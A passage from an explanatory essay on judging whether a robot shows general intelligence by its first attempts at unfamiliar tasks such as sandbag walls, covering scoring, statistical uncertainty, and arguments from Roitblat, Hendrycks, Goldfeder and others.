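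*RoboColosseum* uses a similar method on a larger scale, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries and factories. The comparisons mainly show which model is better, and the best model may still be poor. For example, MolmoAct2 ranked highest of the five specialised robot models in all six task categories but completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks in each.

### Three scores

*First-attempt success* is the share of first attempts that meet the criteria on the card. It is closest to the criterion, but it doesn't show whether practice with blocks helped. A low score also doesn't distinguish a robot that would succeed on its second attempt from one that would never improve.

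*Success relative to the base task* is the success rate on the new task divided by the rate on the base task. If a robot succeeds with 12 of 20 cushion walls and 19 of 20 block towers, the ratio is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. A robot that succeeds 40% of the time with blocks and 36% with cushions has a ratio of 0.90, so a robot can score high while doing poorly on both tasks.

The ratio also depends on how hard the tester made each task, since a lower cushion wall would raise it. Dividing each success rate by the remote operators' rate on the same task corrects for some of this. If the operators build 15 of 20 cushion walls and every block tower, the first robot's ratio becomes (0.60/0.75)/(0.95/1), or about 0.84.

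*Practice saved* compares the robot with a system that never learned the base task, using the formula given earlier for people. Both must reach the same standard, such as nine successes in ten attempts.

The TRI team similarly compared models pretrained on about 1,700 hours of robot data, including more than 500 of the team's own tasks, with models trained from scratch on each new task. In simulation, the pretrained models needed less than 30% as much data on the new tasks to do equally well. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, a pretrained model given 15% of the data did better than a model trained from scratch on all of it.

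Those savings come from everything in the 1,700 hours. To isolate the effect of block stacking, a tester would need two copies of a model with the same training, except that one had practised with blocks and the other had practised something unrelated by the same amount. Even then, a robot with a large saving could still need 300 attempts instead of 1,000. And a robot that built a good sandbag wall at the first attempt, with or without practice on blocks, would score zero because the practice saved it no attempts.

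### How much can a few trials show?

Suppose a robot builds 12 good cushion walls in 20 attempts. Its measured success rate is 60%, but another 20 attempts would probably give a somewhat different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its robot results. For a measured rate *p* in *n* independent trials, it runs between

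[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The robot might really fail more often than it succeeds, or it might succeed more than three times in four. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials for claims about a single task, which narrows the range to about 10 points either side.

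Failing all 20 attempts also doesn't prove that the robot can't do the task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails every attempt is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%, so 14% is the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on *p*. A robot that can build a good wall one time in ten would have about a 12% chance of failing all 20.

Comparisons need still more trials unless the difference is large. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each system. But if a robot that had practiced stacking blocks successfully built 12 of 20 cushion walls and a robot without that practice built 3 of 20, the result would be fairly convincing. If block practice made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

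These calculations assume that one trial doesn't affect the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which simulates industrial work, warns that this assumption is wrong when each job starts from whatever the previous one left behind. It would also be wrong for 20 sandbag walls if the robot kept reusing the same wet bags. The tester should start each trial with dry bags or treat the whole series as a single observation.

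A tester who wants to know how well a robot handles adjacent tasks in general has to count task families as well as trials. Suppose the tester draws three families at random and the robot passes all three. If the robot could pass a share *q* of all the families in the pool, the chance of it passing all three would be about *q*³, which equals 5% when *q* is about 37%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the robot could pass at least 37% of the families. To raise that lower limit to 90%, the robot would have to pass all of 29 randomly drawn families.

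More trials with the same three families hardly help. Imagine a robot that succeeds 90% of the time in half of all families and 10% of the time in the other half, so its true average is 50%. The typical error when a tester estimates this average from *F* families with *m* trials in each is

√(0.16/*F* + 0.09/(*Fm*)).

The first term comes from differences between families and the second from luck within them. Here is how it works out for 60 trials:

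| Families | Trials in each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 23 percentage points |
| 20 | 3 | 10 percentage points |
| 60 | 1 | 6 percentage points |

Even with unlimited trials, three families would leave an error of 23 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* similarly says that the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts when the claim is that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects. An interval calculated by pooling all the trials would not account for the variation between families. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) cautions that the uncertainty shown in its own charts reflects the number of runs, not the variation between tasks.

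Testing more task families costs more, since each needs its own materials, remote operators and human baseline. The families also have to be drawn at random. The cushion, sandbag and fruit tasks were chosen deliberately, so passing all three would not establish even the 37% limit for adjacent tasks in general.

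## Would passing show general intelligence, and would failing show its absence?

Suppose a tester draws the sandbag task from a sealed pool, and a robot that has only ever stacked blocks builds good walls at its first attempts. Anyone who concludes that the robot has general intelligence is relying on an argument like this:

1. The robot does the new task well.
2. Neither the robot nor its developers prepared for that kind of task.
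3. A system that does well without preparation is using an ability that isn't specific to the task.
4. An ability like that works across a wide range of tasks.
5. A system that can do well across a wide range of tasks has general intelligence.

To conclude from a failure that a robot lacks general intelligence, one needs another premise:

6. A system with general intelligence would do the new task well.

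Enough well-scored trials can settle premise 1, and a sealed draw gives good support to premise 2. Premises 3 to 6 are about intelligence in general, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about them.

### Can success reveal the method?

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, rejects inferences of the kind premise 3 describes. He argues that we can't tell from a success how the system achieved it, because a method that works only for that test would also pass. Concluding that a system is generally intelligent because it passed, on the grounds that a generally intelligent system would pass, is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. He compares this to an empty cookie jar, which doesn't show who took the cookies.

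Roitblat's main example is the older ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids and hidden rules. Developers could generate grids, pay people to label each one with the rules it might illustrate, and train a model on the labels. The model would then reproduce other people's reasoning without doing any of its own. Developers could not have every grid labelled, since there are 10⁹⁰⁰ ways to fill a 30 by 30 grid with ten colours, but Roitblat thinks the puzzles use few enough basic ideas to keep the number of patterns manageable. Even so, people could label only a sample, and the model would have to generalise from it.

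Something similar happened with Bongard problems, which show two sets of six drawings and ask what feature the first set shares and the second lacks. In 2018 Sergii Kharagorgiev trained a neural network on a million images made from 24 basic drawing units, then had it solve a simplified version of the problems. The network was given five drawings from each set and only had to choose which of two others matched the first set. Roitblat credits most of the intelligence to Kharagorgiev, who had turned an open question into a choice between two answers. An engineer would help a robot in much the same way by giving it a menu of ten ways to build a wall.

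Roitblat is right that success doesn't prove a system used any particular method, but evidence can still favour one explanation over another. He calls for experiments that test whether a skill is general, and compares them to research on whether animals had learned specific associations or were using concepts. In the trap-tube experiments with crows, researchers tested this by changing details that a narrow method would have depended on.

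A tester who can't see inside a solver can still learn something about its method by enlarging the problem, as one of Roitblat's own puzzles shows. A checkerboard has 64 squares, so 32 dominoes that each cover two squares can cover it exactly. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. Or it could reason that the task is impossible because each domino covers one square of each colour and the two missing corners have the same colour. Both methods give the same answer on this board, but on a much larger one, trying every arrangement would take far too long, while the colour argument would be just as quick.

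Drawing several task families can help in the same way with a robot. Imagine two explanations for a robot's success, with invented numbers. Under one, it has a general method that succeeds in 80% of the families in the pool. Under the other, it has a collection of special-purpose skills that happen to cover a fifth of the families, perhaps because of overlooked items in its training data. It passes 90% of the families it has skills for and 5% of the rest, so its chance of passing a randomly drawn family is

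0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

A pass is therefore 0.80/0.22, or about 3.6, times as likely if the method is general as if it is special-purpose. Someone who initially gave the general method a 10% chance should raise that to 29% after one pass, which still leaves a special-purpose method much more likely. The chance that the method is general rises to 84% after three passes and 99% after five.

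Passing is evidence of general intelligence rather than a narrower skill only when the two explanations predict different results. If every task in the pool involves picking things up and putting them down, a robot that is good only at handling objects will pass as often as one that can also do many other things, so no number of passes would help a tester tell them apart.

### From handling objects to everything else

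Premise 4 is therefore the weakest step in the argument that passing shows general intelligence. A robot's skill at moving things may carry over from blocks to peaches even if the robot still can't draw up a school timetable or explain a rule to a child.

Roitblat points out that a pocket calculator can solve an almost endless number of problems, all of one type. He thinks generality depends on how many types of problem a system can solve, including ill-structured problems, in which nobody has yet settled the goal or the available moves. One of his examples is protecting Venice, where people first had to decide whether to raise the city or put barriers at the entrance to the lagoon. In the sandbag test, the tester has already chosen a wall as the solution and decided where it should go and how long it must hold.

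Roitblat calls this kind of human contribution "anthropogenic debt". He compares a model that does only the last step of solving a problem to a runner who drives most of a marathon and walks over the finish line. That comparison would be unfair to a robot that worked out for itself that it should leave the bags half empty. But he is right that a test with a fixed goal doesn't measure whether a system can choose a sensible goal.

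Scores on different intelligence tests are moderately correlated in people, so one result gives some idea of the others. This may make Premise 4 seem plausible, but the same abilities won't necessarily go together in a machine. Roitblat gives the example of vocabulary, which is some evidence of a child's intelligence but no evidence of a model's, because the designer decides which words the model has. Even within robotics, as described earlier, success with one kind of change was almost unrelated to success with another.

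Adding other kinds of task to the pool would fix this. If half of the task families did not involve handling objects, a robot with only physical skill would fail most of that half. Passing both halves would be good evidence for premise 4, though only for the kinds of task in the pool.

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, was similarly cautious about GPT-6 Astra. According to TNW, he wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI [artificial general intelligence] yet".

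Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. According to Johnson, who describes their argument for the University of California, they look for increasingly demanding levels of evidence instead of one decisive test. The first level includes adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. They judge that the leading language models have reached the first two. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks doesn't by itself entail general intelligence.

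Chen and colleagues use much broader evidence than a robot could provide by building walls. Their evidence therefore supports premise 4 more strongly, but it gives less support to premise 2 because developers train models to do tasks like olympiad problems and exams.

### Failing without hands

Premise 6 is false as it stands. A person who cannot move their arms will fail to lay sandbags but may know how to build a good wall. A language model, which has no arms, might also design a wall that holds back the water.

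The reply is to test planning separately from execution by having a helper carry out the plan, as described earlier. If the wall holds, it seems reasonable to say that the planner understood the task, even though someone else lifted the bags. In this test, a failure counts against the planner only if the plan caused it.

Evaluators also need to check whether a language model was prepared for the task. Flood-fighting manuals are on the internet, so a model that recommends half-filled bags may be repeating one. Roitblat makes this criticism of models that appear to have insights, since they can report solutions already published by people. A fairer test would use materials for which nobody has written a manual, and would show the model photographs after each step so that it can revise its plan.

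The test's settings can also hide an ability, even when the task doesn't require a body. OpenAI describes one ARC-AGI-3 game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the example suggests that the model was able to work out the rules even though it failed in the official test.

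Using the same invented numbers as before, a system with the general method fails 20% of the time, and one with special-purpose skills fails 78% of the time. If both explanations seemed equally likely at first, one failure would reduce the chance that the system has the general method from 50% to about 20%. But if there is also a 50% chance that the robot's gripper can't do the task at all, the failure rates become 60% and 89%, and one failure reduces that chance only to about 40%.

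If a robot builds the wall, its gripper was good enough, so doubts about the gripper don't weaken a success as evidence of general intelligence. A failure is stronger evidence against general intelligence if people have built the wall with the same robot by remote control, because the hardware is then less likely to be the cause.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to separate planning from the body. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) argues that a system needs a body to achieve general intelligence, and that success in the physical world is the most convincing way to demonstrate it. The paper defines embodiment broadly, as sensing and moving in a physical or virtual environment, so a simulated arm would count as a body.

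They anticipate the objection that general intelligence is about planning and reasoning, while motor control is just robotics. They answer that the same argument would also justify removing vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning. Early AI researchers made abstractions of this kind and left out much of what made the real problems hard.

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that good plans depend on physical facts. To plan a usable route, a system needs information such as how much headroom there is and how much weight the floor can bear. A child-sized robot and one as big as a truck would need different plans for the same goal. Written descriptions leave out much of this information. For example, whether someone can eat a banana may depend on whether it is ripe, whose it is and whether it is made of wax.

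These examples show that a planner needs information about the physical world, but not that it needs a body. An engineer can plan a route for a truck she has never driven if she knows its height and weight. The argument for needing a body is stronger with cushions, because the planner may not know what to ask. Someone pressing on a pile can feel it slowly giving way, but might not think to mention this to a planner who sees only photographs.

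A person who cannot move their arms can still have general intelligence, so working arms aren't necessary for it. But such a person has usually spent a lifetime seeing objects fall, and may have handled many of them before losing the use of their arms. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that a system could have general intelligence without any experience of the physical world, which is closer to what Tan and Jaiswal deny.

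Their claim about what is convincing is easier to accept, and they acknowledge that it concerns people's judgement. They think most careful researchers would not be persuaded until a robot had handled a wide range of real tasks in uncontrolled conditions over a long period. A few afternoons of building walls in a laboratory would fall well short of that. For comparison, they point to young children, who know much less than a language model but get by in the world without anyone rebooting or retraining them.

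### Are people general?

Premise 5 implies that people have general intelligence, since they are the usual example of a system that does well across a wide range of tasks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun, deny that people have it in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people are specialists in the tasks that mattered for human survival, and that we feel general because we don't notice what we can't do.

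Their best-known example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers can now easily beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

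The chess example confuses how well people do something with how many kinds of thing they can learn. Carlsen could lose every game to a computer and still be able to learn to cook, drive or lay sandbags. Tasks that people can't learn at all, such as finding their way by echolocation as well as a bat, are better examples of limited generality. But premise 5 requires only a wide range of tasks, so people don't have to be able to learn everything. Chollet, whose definition of intelligence is closest to theirs, already calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, and say that words matter when they set the goal of a field.

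They propose a different goal, *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system with it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills, and they reject fixed lists of skills because the possible skills are endless.

Judging robots by how fast they learn would change how a tester ranks them. Suppose one robot builds six good sandbag walls in its first 20 attempts and never improves. Another fails its first five attempts, but after its tenth it succeeds 90% of the time. The first robot has the better score on early attempts, but Goldfeder and colleagues would prefer the second. Their preference seems right for most purposes, and it fits Bransford and Schwartz's argument for testing how fast people learn.

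A test of how quickly a robot learns new things still has to use tasks it wasn't prepared for. A robot might learn to use sandbags in ten attempts because its makers had already trained it on bags of rice. Someone also has to decide which tasks matter, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to define a task's usefulness.

They also argue that one system shouldn't try to do everything. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem, and expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at each than a specialist. This is compatible with the criterion, because a robot can build a decent sandbag wall without preparation and still be much slower than a machine designed for the job, though that machine is available only if somebody foresaw the need for it.

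### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that people and machines can be more or less general, but deny that they can be ranked on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. To turn this into one number, somebody would have to list all the goals and environments and decide how much each should count. Choices that are about equally reasonable could give very different results.

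Human intelligence has been called "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI's strengths and weaknesses don't go together in the ways we are used to. A person who makes a ridiculous mistake on an easy task usually can't do hard ones either, but that may not be true of a machine.

Researchers can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program gives it the wrong label. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing about what they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments suggesting that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but don't make us doubt that people are intelligent.

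A robot's failure with cushions could have a similarly odd cause. Suppose it judges distance from the patterns on objects, and striped covers make it place every cushion 5 cm too high. An onlooker would conclude that it didn't understand cushions at all, but it might build an excellent wall if the covers were plain. A tester can look for such causes by changing details that should make no difference. If the robot then succeeds, its ability is real but unreliable, and its users would need to know that striped covers make it fail.

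Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that failing at one task, or a small range of tasks, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that succeeding at one kind of task doesn't show that it has broad abilities. So they reject premises 4 and 6. They also think it can be unfair to judge a system outside the environment it suits, as it would be for a dolphin to judge us by how well we get around underwater.

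That argument is weaker against a test with many task families. A robot that failed 25 of 29 families drawn at random from a pool would have shown that it could do few of the tasks in that pool, whatever the reason for each failure, though it might still excel at something outside it.

Some robots can still be compared without a single scale. If robot A passes every family of tasks that robot B passes and several others, A has the wider range, however the families are weighted. If A passes cushions and sandbags while B passes cushions and fruit, the ranking depends on whether sandbags or fruit should count for more. A list of the families each robot passed would therefore be more informative than a total.

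### What if a system has trained on nearly everything?

A robot that had practised with cushions, sandbags, fruit and every other common material would rarely face an unfamiliar job, so its owner might not care whether it could transfer a skill. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general, and the same is true of such a robot.

This is a good objection to using the criterion to measure usefulness. It is a weaker objection to using it as a sign of intelligence because, as Chollet argued, developers can produce skill with enough data. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also separate economic value from general intelligence in *A Definition of AGI*, pointing out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

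Training on everything is also harder than it sounds, because each new kind of variation multiplies the number of tasks. A robot that had to deal with 100 materials, 50 goals and 20 settings would face 100,000 combinations. At five minutes of data for each, the amount Generalist used, it would need about 8,300 hours of data, which a company could collect. If the robot also had to choose among 100 tools, it would face 10 million combinations and need about 830,000 hours.

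The developers would probably train the robot on a small share of the combinations and hope that it could manage the rest. If it did, it would be generalising, though mostly by recombining things it knew. If it had practised every combination, a tester would have no unprepared task to give it, so the criterion would provide no evidence for or against general intelligence, even if the robot did every job perfectly.

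### One robot under four criteria

The alternatives can lead to very different conclusions about the same system. Imagine a robot that stacks blocks well and successfully builds 12 of 20 cushion walls at the first attempt. It fails at all 20 of its first sandbag walls, but after ten practice attempts it builds nine good ones out of ten. It can follow a short instruction but can't read a page or hold a conversation.

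Hendrycks and colleagues would give this robot a very low score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their framework is based on a theory of human mental abilities and awards up to 10% for each of ten areas, including mathematics, memory, and reading and writing. They leave out motor skills and touch to measure the mind separately from its sensors and limbs.

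The abilities most relevant to an unfamiliar building task count for little of the total score. Planning is worth 1%, adaptation (here, working out an unstated rule from feedback) is worth 1%, and induction (discovering the rules behind something's behaviour) is worth 4%. Full marks for these three and for visual perception, visual reasoning and visual scanning would earn the robot 13%. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored the language model GPT-5 at 57% and its predecessor, GPT-4, at 27%.

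GPT-5 earned full marks for planning but none for adaptation, visual reasoning or storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide such gaps. A system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel presumably would too.

The framework tests breadth directly, which a few building tasks can't do for premise 4. But it names the abilities it tests and gives sample questions, which developers can use to prepare a model. To detect this, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or using similar ones. That would catch memorised answers but not a model that had practised each type of question at length. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose the abilities based on how people's test scores group together, and machine abilities may group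 differently.

Hawkins would judge the robot by whether it can do a real job reliably. He argues that researchers have too often invented artificial tasks to match their intuitions about intelligence, and that such tasks have a poor record in AI. Building walls from cushions looks like one of these tasks, whereas laying sandbags and packing fruit are real work.

His proposed tests use ideas from data science. In one, developers train a model only on material written before the paper that introduced Bitcoin, give it the research that the paper drew on, and see whether it can produce something equivalent. In another, they remove a subject from all the training texts in one language, then ask the model to write a textbook on it in that language. A third simulates office work in which the rules occasionally conflict, so the system has to ask for more information or pass the case to a manager.

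The first two tests also require a system to do something missing from its training data, so Hawkins's approach partly overlaps with the criterion. The third would test how a system handles doubtful cases, which wall-building leaves out. A good fruit packer should put a doubtful peach aside for a person to check, but a robot that always packs doubtful peaches could still pass the packing test on a day when the fruit was firm.

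| Criterion | What counts most | Verdict on the imagined robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared tasks | First attempts at adjacent tasks | Some sign of generality with cushions, none with sandbags |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Speed of learning useful tasks | Promising with sandbags, if it learned faster than people do |
| *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten cognitive abilities, without motor skills | Very low; at most 13% from the abilities most relevant to building |
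| Robust competence (Hawkins) | Reliable performance of real work | Possibly ready to lay sandbags after practice; a 60% success rate would be too low for most jobs |

Hawkins's view differs most from the criterion in the case of the practised robot. Someone who needs a flood wall is far better off with nine good walls out of ten after a little practice than with a few lucky first attempts. But the robot's 20 failures with sandbags also matter to someone who wants to know how it will cope with the next unfamiliar material, because there may be no time to practise when the river is already rising.
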